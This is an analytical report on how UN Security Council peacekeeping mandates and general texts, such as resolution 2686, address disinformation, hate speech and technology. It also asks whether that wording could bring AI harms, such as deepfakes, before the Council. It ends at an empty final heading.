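# AI harms in UN peacekeeping and civilian-protection mandates as a way into the Security Council

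## The Security Council, peace operations and their mandates

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Its tools include two kinds of peace operations: peacekeeping missions, which usually include soldiers and police, and special political missions, which are staffed mostly by civilians. Each operates under a mandate, the tasks and powers that the Council gives it for a fixed period. For several years the Council has asked some missions to monitor and counter false information and hate speech, because both have endangered peacekeepers and civilians. Artificial intelligence (AI) now makes such material cheaper and quicker to produce. Mandates might therefore offer a way to raise AI in the Council, whose members disagree about whether the subject belongs there.

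### Members, votes and texts

The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two years at a time. A resolution passes with nine votes in favour unless a permanent member votes against it, which is the veto. A permanent member that dislikes a text but can live with it may abstain, and the text still passes. Single words can hold up a vote. Over Gaza, members argued about whether to write "ceasefire" or "cessation of hostilities", an episode in the United Nations' *How does a Security Council resolution get adopted?*

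Resolutions are the Council's strongest texts and can bind all 193 UN member states. A presidential statement carries less weight. The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and the president issues the statement on the Council's behalf once all 15 members accept the wording. In one respect, this makes a statement harder to get than a resolution, because a reluctant member cannot simply abstain and an elected member can block it as easily as a permanent one. Over the past decade, the Council adopted 50 to 60 resolutions and seven to ten presidential statements in an average year, according to *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's negotiations. Both figures have fallen lately, with resolutions down to the low 40s.

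Some of these texts concern one country or mission. General texts, such as resolution 2686 of 2023 on intolerance and hate speech, cover a subject wherever it arises.

An Arria-formula meeting produces no formal text. One or more Council members call it and invite the others, often with outside speakers. There is usually no official record either, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) explains, though organisers have found ways to document a meeting, for instance by asking the Council's president to circulate a summary or the concept note as a Council document. The format is useful when members cannot agree to meet formally, as in February 2013, when they used it to discuss climate change and security (Security Council Report, *Arria-formula Meetings*). Members have also used it for nearly two-thirds of the 23 meetings on technology that Security Council Report's *Maintaining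 International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) counts since late 2016.

### The life of a mandate

The current mandate of MONUSCO, the peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is a convenient example of how mandates are made. Like most, it began with a penholder, the Council member that drafts the text on a given country or subject and runs the negotiations. France is the penholder for the Congo. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold the pen on most files, which China, Russia and many elected members resent.

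Penholders follow no fixed procedure, but Security Council Report describes what a diligent one does. The penholder sounds out the other permanent members and, on African files, the three African members. It also consults the host government, the countries that supply troops and police, the UN Secretariat and the mission. Then it sends a draft to all 15 members and negotiates line by line. The vote typically comes two to three weeks after the first full draft.

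According to Security Council Report's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2025), France circulated its draft resolution on 5 December 2025 and held negotiations on 9, 12 and 17 December. It put the text "under silence" three times, meaning that the wording would stand unless a member objected by a deadline. China and Russia objected each time. On 18 December France put a compromise "in blue", the form a draft takes when it is ready for a vote, and the Council adopted it the next day as resolution 2808. The vote was 15 to 0, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting.

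The Council's vote was unanimous, but members had disagreed over the text during negotiations. China and Russia had first wanted a technical rollover, which extends the old mandate unchanged. The United States wanted ceasefire monitoring among the mission's priority tasks, but China and Russia apparently replied that the mission should not be subordinate to peace processes run from outside the UN. France dropped the task from the priorities and put support for a ceasefire in a less prominent part of the text. The United States also tried to remove the references to misinformation and disinformation, and France changed the wording to accommodate this.

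That last dispute is easier to understand given that Council drafters rely heavily on agreed language. This is wording that the Council has already adopted, and members reuse it because it has already been negotiated. A phrase in one mandate has a fair chance of surviving the next renewal, but any member can reopen it.

Once the Council has adopted a mandate, the mission carries it out and the Secretary-General reports back, in MONUSCO's case every quarter. In Resolution 2808, the Council also asked for an assessment of the ceasefire arrangements by 1 March 2026, with proposals for how the mission might support them. Members could act on the assessment before the mandate expired, and Security Council Report's *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) expected them to consider a resolution adjusting the mandate that month.

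The mandate expires on 20 December 2026. The Council can then renew it, change the mission's priorities or prepare a further stage of withdrawal, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). The Council has renewed other missions on varied terms. In March 2026 it extended its mission in Afghanistan for only three months, to allow more time for negotiation. In November it renewed the mission in the Central African Republic for a year but cut the ceiling for soldiers by 2,046, to 12,000, and for police by 734, to 2,265, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026).

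The Council must take up the Congo again before the mission's mandate expires, or the mission loses its authority. This makes the expiry date useful to anyone who wants the Council's attention. AI and other technologies have no agenda item or reporting cycle of their own, so the Council meets on them only if a member calls a meeting.

### Host-state consent

UN peacekeeping depends on the consent of the main parties to a conflict, above all the host government. In practice, this is true even for a mission like MONUSCO, which the Council renewed under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the chapter on binding measures. In November 2023 the Congolese government asked the mission to begin leaving, and by June 2024 its peacekeepers had withdrawn from South Kivu province. When the rebel group M23 captured the South Kivu town of Uvira in December 2025, many Council members wanted peacekeepers back there.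 As a compromise, resolution 2808 allows them to return only for ceasefire monitoring, when the mission judges that conditions permit, and with written notice to the Council.

Host governments also influence the drafting. Mali wrote to the Council in March 2023 to reject France as penholder. The United Kingdom explored a Council text that might have prepared a successor to the UN political mission in Somalia, due to finish in October 2026. According to Security Council Report, the text made no progress, largely because Somalia, then an elected member of the Council, was uncomfortable with the idea.

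A government's consent does not guarantee that a mission stays. In 2025 the United States forced an end date of 31 December 2026 on UNIFIL, the UN force in southern Lebanon. After a new war broke out between Israel and Hezbollah, Lebanon asked for an extension. Naharnet's *‘Strong support’ at UN to extend UNIFIL for limited period* (2026) reports that most, but not all, Council members favoured one in August 2026. Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that all 15 members approved a statement of support for the force in November, but the Council's president would not tell reporters whether that support went beyond the end date. A mission that monitors online speech therefore depends on both its host government and the Council's permanent members, since either can make it leave.

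### Protection of civilians

The phrase "protection of civilians" has two meanings at the UN, one of which is a task in a mission's mandate. Protecting civilians is one of MONUSCO's three priorities, alongside disarming fighters and helping to reform the security services, and it extends to offensive operations against armed groups. The task is limited geographically, since MONUSCO ordinarily operates only in the provinces of North Kivu and Ituri.

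Protection of civilians has also been a general item on the Council's agenda since 1999. Under this item, which is limited to armed conflict, members discuss the treatment of civilians anywhere, including in wars where the UN has no mission. Language on hate speech in MONUSCO's mandate directs one mission in one country, whereas the same language in a general text on civilians would be addressed to governments and warring parties everywhere.

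### What the Charter allows

The Council's authority comes from the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. In Article 24(1), member states give the Council primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The threshold for opening an investigation is low. Under Article 34, the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace.

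Article 39 is the more serious step. Under it, the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, or that a state or armed group has already broken the peace or committed aggression. That finding allows binding measures under Chapter VII, including sanctions and the cutting of communications under Article 41, and force under Article 42. The finding is a political judgement rather than a strictly legal one, so members have wide latitude, and they have used it for much more than war. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it described COVID-19 only as "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase much closer to Article 34 than to Article 39. The Council can therefore mention a danger, or even debate it at length, without finding a threat to the peace.

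None of these three articles names a technology. Article 41 does mention the telegraph and radio, but as examples of communications that the Council may interrupt. Security Council Report describes the Charter as technology-neutral because its main provisions on peace and security concern effects and consequences, whatever the means. The International Court of Justice likewise wrote in 1996 that the rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". So if an AI system caused or threatened harm on a sufficient scale, the Council could take it up without amending the Charter, though it would need the votes. Russia has questioned how AI as an overarching theme relates to the Council's mandate at all.

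### Misinformation, disinformation and hate speech

Much of the mandate language relies on a few terms, and governments have never agreed on how to define them. UN missions use working definitions from UN Peacekeeping's *Promoting Information Integrity and Tackling Harmful Information in Peacekeeping Settings*. Misinformation is inaccurate information that people pass on without knowing it is false. Disinformation is inaccurate information that people spread in order to deceive and to do serious harm. Hate speech is communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of their identity.

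Misinformation and disinformation are both false, while hate speech need not be. Misinformation differs from disinformation only in what the speaker knows and intends, and a mission officer looking at a post on a phone often cannot tell which it is. The same rumour can be disinformation when its inventor posts it and misinformation when people who believe it forward it.

The fourth term, information integrity, describes the condition that missions are supposed to promote, an information environment in which people have full freedom of expression and everyone can find information that is accurate, reliable and free from discrimination and hate. The definition includes freedom of expression because missions make mistakes and sometimes commit abuses, and people must be able to say so without the UN treating the complaint as an attack.

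The definitions do not distinguish between disinformation written by a person and disinformation generated by AI. A mission authorized to counter disinformation is therefore already authorized, at least on paper, to counter the AI-generated kind. AI has nonetheless begun to appear in the accompanying guidance. UN Peacekeeping now lists a July 2026 procedure on the use of AI-generated audiovisual content.

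### Two kinds of AI harm

Some AI harms would occur in places with an armed conflict or a UN mission and endanger the people whom mandates exist to protect. Someone could use AI to fake a recording in which a peacekeeping commander promises weapons to a rebel group, and a crowd could attack the next patrol. An armed group could generate hate speech against a minority in several local languages in the weeks before it raids that minority's villages.

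Wider AI risks can arise outside conflict zones. Security Council Report warns that AI may lower the cost and expertise required to develop biological weapons, and it cites UN advisory work on systems that nobody can control or contain. An engineered pathogen could escape or be released in a city far from any peacekeeping mission, and a loss of control over an advanced system might begin in a company's data centre. The two categories of risk overlap somewhat, since an armed group in a mission's area might seek a biological weapon, and a cyberattack on a hospital could come in war or in peace. But most cases fall fairly clearly into one category.

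Mandates deal with AI harms in conflict zones, in named countries and for about a year at a time. Can the Council's wording on protecting missions and civilians also be used to bring wider AI risks before it?

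## The Council's general texts on false information, hate speech and technology in peacekeeping

Between 2013 and 2023, the Council went from arguing about surveillance drones to asking its peace operations in general to monitor hate speech. It did this in general texts, leaving the details to each mandate. Neither its 2022 statement on false information nor its 2023 resolution on hate speech mentions AI, although some missions were already using it by 2021.

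### Drones in the Congo

In January 2013 Council members took note of the UN Secretariat's plan to try out unarmed drones in the Congo but attached conditions, according to Security Council Report's *Open Debate on New Trends in UN Peacekeeping* (2014). The drones were to improve the mission's knowledge of its surroundings, members would consider their use case by case, and the trial would not prejudge other UN bodies' conclusions on the legal, financial and technical questions. Russia added that June that the trial did not give other missions carte blanche. The drones arrived in December 2013, and commercial contractors operated them to track armed groups, monitor camps for displaced people and scout large areas.

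As Council president in June 2014, Russia called a debate on new trends in peacekeeping that was open to states outside the Council. Many of the nearly 50 speakers agreed that drones and other new technologies could be useful. According to the UN's summary, the United Kingdom wanted the UN to consider drones for South Sudan and Mali, where missions had to cover large areas with limited troops. France's ambassador liked them partly because they saved money on troops, according to UN footage of the meeting. The Congolese representative, whose government hosted the trial, also welcomed them.

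Member states disagreed about law, sovereignty and data. Drones near a border can see into the neighbouring country, and the Philippines insisted that modern technology must respect sovereignty and territorial integrity. Chile wanted a legal framework, and China wanted member states to study the legal implications in depth. Russia asked who would oversee the information that drones collected. Malaysia worried that equipment from private companies might leak information to third parties, and Argentina could accept drones only under UN control.

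The United States, by contrast, argued that missions, not the Council, should decide about access to new technology. On that view, a drone is equipment like a helicopter or a radio, and Council members have little reason to negotiate about it. Other members saw drones as a political question because surveillance affects the host state and its neighbours. The objections to drones in 2014 concerned what the UN might do with technology, while the harm others might do with it became a larger concern later.

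### The digital strategy of 2021

In November 2020 the heads of the UN departments responsible for peace operations, operational support and management began work on a Strategy for the Digital Transformation of UN Peacekeeping. UN Peacekeeping reports that the preparation involved over 100 consultations. An outside "Red Team" reviewed the recommendations, and the departments released the 33-page strategy in August 2021. As a Secretariat plan, it places no obligations on governments, but the Council soon took note of it.

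Hansen and Miyashita (2021) explain its four goals in *UN Peacekeeping Embraces the Digital World*. Miyashita led policy planning in the UN's Department of Peace Operations, so their account is partly an insider's. One goal was to innovate, chiefly by connecting people in the field with developers so that new tools would address missions' real problems. Another was to make better use of existing technology through training and compatible systems. Over half of the roughly 500 staff who answered a survey thought that key tools were unused or underused.

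Another goal was to detect, analyse and address threats, including cyberattacks, remotely triggered bombs and hostile drones. It also included an "integrated approach" to misinformation, disinformation and hate speech, so that a mission's branches would work together. The remaining goal was to use technology responsibly, with ethical principles for handling data, regular reviews and a way for people to complain.

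The departments treated AI as both a danger and a tool. According to Computer Weekly's *UN launches peacekeeping digital transformation strategy*, they warned of "a convergence of artificial intelligence and dual-use technologies", meaning technologies that people design for good purposes but can also turn into weapons. They listed disinformation, incitement through hate speech, surveillance, recruitment into armed groups and cyberattacks among the harmful uses of digital technologies. They also raised the problem of bias in algorithms that process and analyse data, which could affect a mission's own work.

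Kavanagh (2021), a researcher at King's College London, illustrated the danger with a semi-fictional case. In it, a deepfake video shows the head of a UN mission attacking the main opposition party. Four hours later, the mission has neither reached the social media platform nor made a public statement, and someone throws a stone through the window of a UN vehicle in an opposition stronghold. The scenario shows that specialists were thinking about AI-generated false information in peacekeeping by September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, though it is not evidence that such an attack had happened.

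Missions were meanwhile using AI themselves. When Secretary-General António Guterres presented the strategy to the Council on 18 August 2021, he said the mission in Mali used machine learning to detect hate speech. The mission in the Congo used AI to monitor social media and learn what people thought of its work, according to the UN's summary (2021) of the meeting.

To carry out the strategy, the departments proposed a new innovation and digital transformation team at headquarters, and Guterres asked governments for training, equipment and funds over the following three years. Hansen and Miyashita thought the plan would change nothing unless leaders in the field and at headquarters pushed it. They also pointed out that most troop-contributing countries had limited digital access and skills, a gap most obvious where security mattered most. Kavanagh called the strategy "a big ask" for the organisation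 and governments.

Nearly two years later, much of the work was still preparatory. An overview by the UN (2023) describes a headquarters team that was still recruiting and an assessment of the technology available to soldiers and police. The missions in Cyprus and the Central African Republic were testing an improved situational awareness system based on Unite Aware, a platform where staff record incidents and track patrols. Another group was preparing guidance and tools for handling misinformation and disinformation. AI is not among the overview's priorities.

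The most lasting result for this subject is probably the Information Integrity Unit, which gives missions guidance, training and tools for dealing with false information and hate speech. According to UN Peacekeeping, the Department of Peace Operations and member states set it up in 2023. The digital team at headquarters remains small, but UN Peacekeeping now also offers staff training in generative AI, which produces text, images and sound.

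### The 2021 presidential statement on technology

As Council president in August 2021, India organised a ministerial debate centred on the new strategy and proposed a presidential statement, which the Council adopted as S/PRST/2021/17. The Council had often mentioned technology before, but this was its first separate presidential statement on technology in peacekeeping, according to Security Council Report's *Peacekeeping* (2021).

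India addressed the old worries in its concept note, the paper that a presidency circulates to guide a debate. It argued that technology must not become a euphemism for "non-transparent or intrusive technology" with narrow political purposes. The negotiations were apparently not contentious, though members twice objected to the draft under the silence procedure. One wanted a reference to gender, which India added. Another wanted to limit the text to the safety of peacekeepers, but the compromise also covered the protection of civilians.

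In the statement the Council recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier", meaning that it could let a mission do more with the same people. It encouraged missions to make better use of digital tools and asked that technology meet the practical needs of people on the ground. It also encouraged the Secretary-General to report on new technology "as appropriate", which left much to his judgment. China supported the statement but said that missions must respect the sovereignty and will of host countries when they use new technology. China had raised the same concern in 2014, but this time it did not prevent all 15 members from agreeing on a text.

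Some speakers also discussed hostile uses of technology. Kenya's representative told the Council that terrorist and criminal groups were increasingly using drones and AI in their attacks, and were spreading information online that endangered peacekeepers and civilians. The Council's next general text in this area addressed the spread of such information.

### The 2022 presidential statement on strategic communications

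Brazil drafted the statement and chaired the debate on 12 July 2022. Strategic communications are a mission's planned efforts to explain itself and win support through radio, social media, meetings and press contacts. Guterres briefed the Council with the commander of the UN force in the Congo and Jenna Russo of the International Peace Institute, a research organisation, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our July Forecast* (2022). The commander said that armed groups used "regular information warfare techniques" and that their fake news was hard to tell from reality, as The New Arab's *UN stresses key communications role to combat disinformation on peacekeeping operations* reports.

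In the resulting *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (S/PRST/2022/5, 2022), the Council expressed "great concern" that false information about peacekeeping operations was increasing and might harm missions and their staff. Its main remedy was better communication. Missions should provide accurate content, including in local languages, and coordinate with national authorities where appropriate. Mission leaders should make sure that soldiers, police and civilian staff all take part.

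The Council asked the Secretary-General to deliver a review of strategic communications across peacekeeping by 15 April 2023, covering what missions could do, how they affected local communities and what they lacked. It also asked him to cover communications, "as applicable", in his regular reports on individual missions. The second request has a longer-lasting effect because it adds the subject to reports that the Council already receives.

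The statement's central passage addresses falsehoods about peacekeeping operations, so it does not cover a rumour that sets one village against another unless the rumour also involves the mission. The Council called communications an important part of protecting civilians but did not ask missions to monitor social media. The statement does not mention hate speech or AI, and it covers peacekeeping operations but not special political missions.

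### Resolution 2686

The Council went further on 14 June 2023 with resolution 2686 on tolerance and international peace and security, which the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom drafted. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2686 (2023)* (2023) has a long preamble and 16 numbered paragraphs, six of which matter most for speech, false information and missions.

| Paragraph | Verb | Addressed to | Content |
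|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises | No one in particular | Hate speech, racism, xenophobia, gender discrimination and acts of extremism can help to start, worsen or revive conflict |
| 2 | Urges | States and international and regional organisations | Publicly condemn violence, hate speech and extremism, consistently with free expression |
| 3 | Encourages | Religious and community leaders, media, social media platforms and others | Speak out against hate speech, share good practices, and address hate speech and extremism that lead to or worsen armed conflict |
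| 10 | Condemns | No one in particular | Misinformation, disinformation and incitement to violence against UN peacekeeping operations |
| 11 | Requests | Peacekeeping and special political missions | Monitor hate speech, racism and acts of extremism that harm peace and security, and cover them in regular reports |
| 16 | Requests | The Secretary-General | Brief the Council by 14 June 2024, and swiftly inform it of related threats to peace |

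The other paragraphs deal mainly with human rights, education, religious dialogue and the participation of women. The Council uses "requests" only in paragraphs 11 and 16, both addressed to UN officials. It uses firmer language for governments than for companies, but only urges governments to act. The resolution sets no consequence for a social media platform that ignores paragraph 3.

Paragraph 11 is the most directly useful to missions, but it has two limits. Missions must act "within their respective mandates", so they gain no new powers. The Council also asks them to monitor hate speech, racism and extremism, but not false information, which it condemns in paragraph 10 without asking anyone to track it. The wording of paragraph 10 is slightly odd, since the Council condemns misinformation "intended" to harm peacekeepers or their work, but people who pass on misinformation do so, by definition,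 in good faith.

In the resolution's preamble, the Council says that strategic communications help to counter disinformation and misinformation and so protect peacekeepers and their ability to carry out mandates. The drafters took this language, with little change, from Brazil's presidential statement of the year before, which all 15 members had accepted.

The resolution does not mention AI. Its nearest references are to social media and other internet platforms, as places where hate speech and false information spread and as possible partners in promoting tolerance. A mission can still monitor AI-generated hate speech under paragraph 11, but the resolution contains no language on AI that Council members could reuse and gives them no reason to ask missions how much of what they find is AI-generated.

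### Extremism and free expression

All 15 members voted for the resolution. The UAE Mission to the UN (2023) called it historic, saying that the Council had never recognised hate speech and extremism as possible causes of conflict. The general link to conflict was new, but the Council had already condemned incitement to terrorism in a 2005 resolution.

The vote was unanimous, but France had reservations. Its ambassador said before the vote that tolerance and fraternity were open to contradictory interpretations. In his view, religious questions had no place in the Council, and nobody could address them without considering freedom of expression as a whole. He also found the text selective and too weak in several areas, according to the UN's summary (2023).

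Switzerland's main objection was that the resolution refers to "extremism" rather than "violent extremism". Its representative said that without the adjective, a government could use the term arbitrarily against people exercising free expression, and that "extremism" should describe actions, not ideas. He also regretted that the resolution did not cite the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting free expression. Malta said it would read "extremism" as violent extremism that leads to terrorism, and the United States said that even extreme opinions must be protected.

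The UAE and the United Kingdom left the adjective out because they wanted to address extremism before it became violent, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing on the Implementation of Resolution 2686 on Tolerance and International Peace* (2024). During the difficult negotiations, they compromised by adding context, such as a reference to extremism "driving the outbreak, escalation and recurrence of conflict".

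The Swiss objection matters in practice because a mission that reports on "acts of extremism" works with the consent of the host government, which may have its own view of who the extremists are. The resolution reduces this risk by referring to human rights and by requiring that the acts harm peace and security. But the Council did not define "extremism", so much depends on how each mission interprets it.

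### The Arria-formula meeting on AI

Six months later, on 19 December 2023, the UAE and Albania held an Arria-formula meeting on AI's effects on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. They intended it to build on resolution 2686, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on “Artificial Intelligence”* (2023). The scheduled briefers were the UN's communications chief Melissa Fleming, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, and a founder of a company that used AI to combat online harms.

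In their concept note, the organisers warned that AI could "compound threats and intensify conflicts by spreading hate speech". They asked members what could prevent AI from spreading incitement and false information in armed conflict, and how AI could help missions to communicate, gather information and protect people. They also asked what tools the Council should use to judge AI's "disruptive capability", both within its overall mandate and in particular countries. This last question could cover much more than hate speech, and the note also mentioned cyberattacks and election interference.

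Albania's ambassador said that human moderation of online content had proved faulty and costly, and that AI could flag hate speech in real time. He warned that AI could also suppress legitimate speech or invade people's privacy, so humans must remain part of the process, according to Albania's Mission to the UN (2023). He was applying to AI a concern for free expression similar to the one Switzerland had raised in June.

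This meeting is the clearest case so far of members moving from general language on hate speech to a discussion of AI. It drew on resolution 2686, but the organisers also meant it to build on a formal Council briefing on AI that the United Kingdom had held in July 2023, so members might well have met on AI and disinformation without the resolution. At that briefing, Brazil and Russia had been wary of making AI a Council subject. The later meeting produced no formal text, and both organisers left the Council less than two weeks afterwards when their terms ended.

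### What followed

In May 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2730, drafted by Switzerland, on the protection of humanitarian workers and UN personnel. Fourteen members voted for it and Russia abstained. The Council condemned disinformation and incitement to violence against these workers, as it had for peacekeepers in resolution 2686. Aid workers operate in many wars where the UN has no peacekeeping mission, so resolution 2730 extended the Council's concern with false information to places outside any mission's mandate.

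On 14 June 2024, the last permitted day, Alice Wairimu Nderitu, the UN's special adviser on preventing genocide, gave the briefing that the Council had requested in resolution 2686. She told members that the Council had addressed hate speech in seven further resolutions over the year, on the Central African Republic, the Congo, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan and the Middle East. She did not say how many of them took their wording from resolution 2686.

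Nderitu also described what missions were doing, according to the meeting record, published as the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). Her examples included comic radio sketches about intolerance in the Congo and radios for community leaders in Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan where few people have internet access. The UN mission in the Yemeni port of Hudaydah was using digital technologies to analyse public sentiment. These examples do not show whether hate speech or violence fell as a result.

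Council members mostly returned to their own concerns. Russia devoted much of its statement to the treatment of Russian speakers and the Orthodox Church in Ukraine, and Algeria spoke about Gaza. The United States repeated that the resolution gave no government a licence to repress dissent. The UN's *Intolerance, Hate Speech Often Very Cause of Wars, Conflicts, Speaker Tells Security* records no mention of AI in Nderitu's briefing or the statements, although an Arria-formula meeting had linked AI to the same resolution six months earlier.

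The follow-up was weakest on early warning. In paragraph 16, the Council had asked the Secretary-General to inform it swiftly of threats to peace connected with hate speech and extremism, and had promised to give such information its full attention. A year later, Security Council Report found no sign that he had sent any such warning. Nderitu asked for more regular briefings, but the resolution required only the one she was giving. The continuing duty is in paragraph 11, under which missions monitor hate speech and include it in their regular reports, as far as their mandates allow.

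## What mission mandates say, and how their wording changed

Under resolution 2686, missions monitor hate speech only as far as their mandates allow, so the wording of each mandate matters. The earliest relevant mandate that Security Council Report lists dates from 12 May 2022, when the Council gave the UN force in Abyei a task on disinformation, two months before Brazil's presidential statement on strategic communications. By July 2024, the mandates of eight missions addressed the subject.

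The table compares them. For the entries marked "task" from 2022 to 2024, it follows Security Council Report's summary of the resolutions.

| Mission | Resolution | Addressed to | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Interim Security Force for Abyei (UNISFA) | 2630 (2022) | Mission | Task | Improve strategic communications and counter disinformation |
| UNISFA | 2802 (2025) | Mission | Emphasises the need | Promote information integrity and counter "false and falsified information" through local communications |
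| UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) | 2650 (2022) | Mission | Task | As for UNISFA in 2022 |
| UN stabilization mission in the Central African Republic (MINUSCA) | 2659 (2022) | Mission | Task | As for UNISFA in 2022 |
| UN stabilization mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (MONUSCO) | 2666 (2022), 2717 (2023) | Mission | Task | As for UNISFA in 2022; from 2023 also linked to the withdrawal from South Kivu |
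| UN stabilization mission in Mali (MINUSMA) | 2690 (2023) | Mission | Task | Counter disinformation during the mission's withdrawal |
| UN Peacekeeping Force in Cyprus (UNFICYP) | 2723 (2024) | Mission | Requests | Strengthen existing efforts to monitor and counter misinformation and disinformation |
| UN Integrated Office in Haiti (BINUH), a special political mission | 2743 (2024) | Mission | Task | As for UNISFA in 2022 |
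| UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS) | 2729 (2024) | All parties | Calls upon | Refrain from misinformation and disinformation campaigns aimed at the mission |
| UNMISS | 2779 (2025) | Parties and government | Calls upon | Parties: stop spreading "false and falsified information" that undermines the mission. Government: counter hate speech |
| UNMISS | 2779 (2025) | Mission | Task | Monitor, investigate and report on hate speech and incitement to violence |
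| UNMISS | 2820 (2026) | Mission | Task | Monitor, investigate and report on the intentional spread of "false and falsified information" and on incitement to violence |

In these passages the Council mostly instructs its own missions, usually to communicate better, though its aims vary more. In Mali and South Kivu, it was concerned that false stories during a withdrawal could endanger civilians, UN staff and aid workers. For Abyei in 2025, it put the information work in the paragraph on protecting civilians, alongside early warning and deploying troops to high-risk areas.

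The South Sudan mandate has the most detailed wording. The draft that became resolution 2779, published as the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2025), covers all three aims. The call on the parties protects the mission, and the monitoring of hate speech and incitement is mainly meant to benefit civilians. In the preamble, the Council also says that elections should be "undisturbed by false and falsified information", which concerns the political process.

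The verbs in that text show how seriously the Council took each problem. In one paragraph, the Council "demands" that the parties end the fighting and refrain from violence against civilians, but only "calls upon" them to stop spreading falsehoods about the mission. The monitoring task is firmer than either, at least for UN staff, because it is among the tasks the Council has decided the mission shall carry out.

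### From "misinformation" to "false and falsified information"

The United States is the penholder for South Sudan and Abyei. In April 2025 it circulated a draft renewal of the UNMISS mandate that removed the language on misinformation and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2025). Algeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia and Guyana, negotiating as a group, opposed the deletion. The European members, Panama and South Korea objected more broadly to the American changes to agreed language, which also affected gender, climate change and human rights.

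The Council extended the old mandate until 9 May to allow more time for talks. After three revised drafts, the United States restored most of the agreed language on gender and all of the agreed language on climate change. In an apparent compromise, the new text replaced "misinformation and disinformation" with "false and falsified information". The Council adopted it on 8 May by 12 votes to none, with three abstentions (UN Security Council, *Resolution 2779 (2025)*, 2025). China, which abstained with Pakistan and Russia, complained that the resolution was too harsh on South Sudan's government.

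So the United States asked for the old terms to be removed, and the subject stayed in the text only because they were replaced. Its reasons are less clear. According to Security Council Report's summary, the United States criticised the South Sudanese government in its statement before the vote but did not discuss the terms. A year later, Security Council Report described the changes as in line with the current US administration's priorities. The same drafts altered the wording on gender and climate, so the United States was probably applying a general policy rather than responding to anything in South Sudan.

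The new phrase was still in use in November 2025, when the United States included it in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2802 (2025)* (2025) on Abyei. Council members argued at length over the text, mainly because it linked the mission's future to progress by Sudan and South Sudan, but Security Council Report's *UN Interim Security Force for Abyei* (2025) mentions no dispute over false information. The Council also asked the force to "promote information integrity", in line with the recommendations of a strategic review by the Secretary-General. That is the UN's own term, so the United States was evidently willing to accept some of the UN's vocabulary on the subject.

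The American preference also reached a text that the United States did not draft, when France accommodated it in MONUSCO's mandate in December 2025.

The clearest test came in April 2026, when UNMISS was up for renewal again. France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia coordinated their positions, and some members, including these four, asked for the old terms back. According to Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2026), the United States apparently refused, but it gave way on other points, such as keeping the mission's advisers on gender and child protection. This time it also replaced "climate change" with "environmental change, flooding and drought". The Council adopted the text on 30 April as resolution 2820, with 13 votes in favour and abstentions from China and Russia.

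The practice of reusing agreed language favors whatever wording is current. In 2025 the United States had to argue for a change, but by 2026 the four European members were asking to change the previous year's text. Wording on AI would probably be hard to add to a mandate for the same reason, and hard to remove once adopted.

### What the new words cover

Unlike the old terms, "false and falsified information" describes only the content, not what the speaker knows or intends. A mission can apply the term to a rumour without deciding whether the people who repeat it believe it. "Falsified" suggests that somebody has altered or fabricated the material, so the phrase fits a deepfake at least as well as the old terms.

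For UNMISS, however, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2820 (2026)* again refers to intent, tasking the mission to monitor, investigate and report on the "intentional dissemination" of such information. "Intentional" could mean that the person knows the information is false, or only that they meant to pass it on. On the first reading, the mission would have no specific task concerning rumours that people spread in good faith, even if those rumours led to an attack.

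The 2026 mandate differs from its predecessor in other ways that may matter more than the choice of terms:

- False information is now something for the mission to investigate. In 2025 the mission's task covered hate speech and incitement, and false information came up in the call on the parties.
- The call on the parties to stop spreading falsehoods is gone, as is the call on the government to counter hate speech.
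- "Hate speech" no longer appears anywhere in the resolution. The mission still monitors incitement to violence, "including on ethnic grounds", but contempt for an ethnic group that stops short of incitement has no explicit place in its tasks.
- The preamble no longer links false information to elections.

UNMISS can probably still monitor hate speech under resolution 2686 and as part of its general human rights work. But the Council has narrowed its specific requests and no longer addresses the people who spread hate speech. These changes were part of a wider American effort to streamline the mandate. Resolution 2820 is seven pages long, while the previous year's draft was 14. A penholder who wants shorter mandates is unlikely to welcome a new paragraph on AI.

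### AI, drones and cyber threats

Security Council Report's study of technology in the Council's work includes a preliminary collection of agreed language, and none of the mission mandates quoted there mentions AI, deepfakes or cyber threats. The collection leaves out several mandates that the study discusses elsewhere, so a mandate outside it could still mention one of these. Resolution 2820, one of the most recent mandates, mentions none of them. In its only passage on technology, the Council asks UNMISS to consider how it can "leverage technology" to protect civilians, gather information and know what is happening around it. The language closest to digital harm is the phrase "including through social media", which the Council used for South Sudan in 2024 and 2025 and dropped in 2026.

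Drones are the exception. In March 2013, two months after Council members had cautiously taken note of the drone trial in the Congo, the Council added the aircraft to MONUSCO's mandate in resolution 2098. MONUSCO was to observe the flow of fighters and weapons across the country's eastern border, including with surveillance by unmanned aircraft.

This shows that the Council will name a technology in a mandate when it has a practical reason to, as in 2013, when the mission wanted to use a politically sensitive tool. The Council has been slower to name a technology as a threat. After drones killed six peacekeepers at UNISFA's logistics base in Kadugli, Sudan, in December 2025, the Council condemned the attack in a press statement, which does not change a mission's tasks.

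### How missions put the wording into practice

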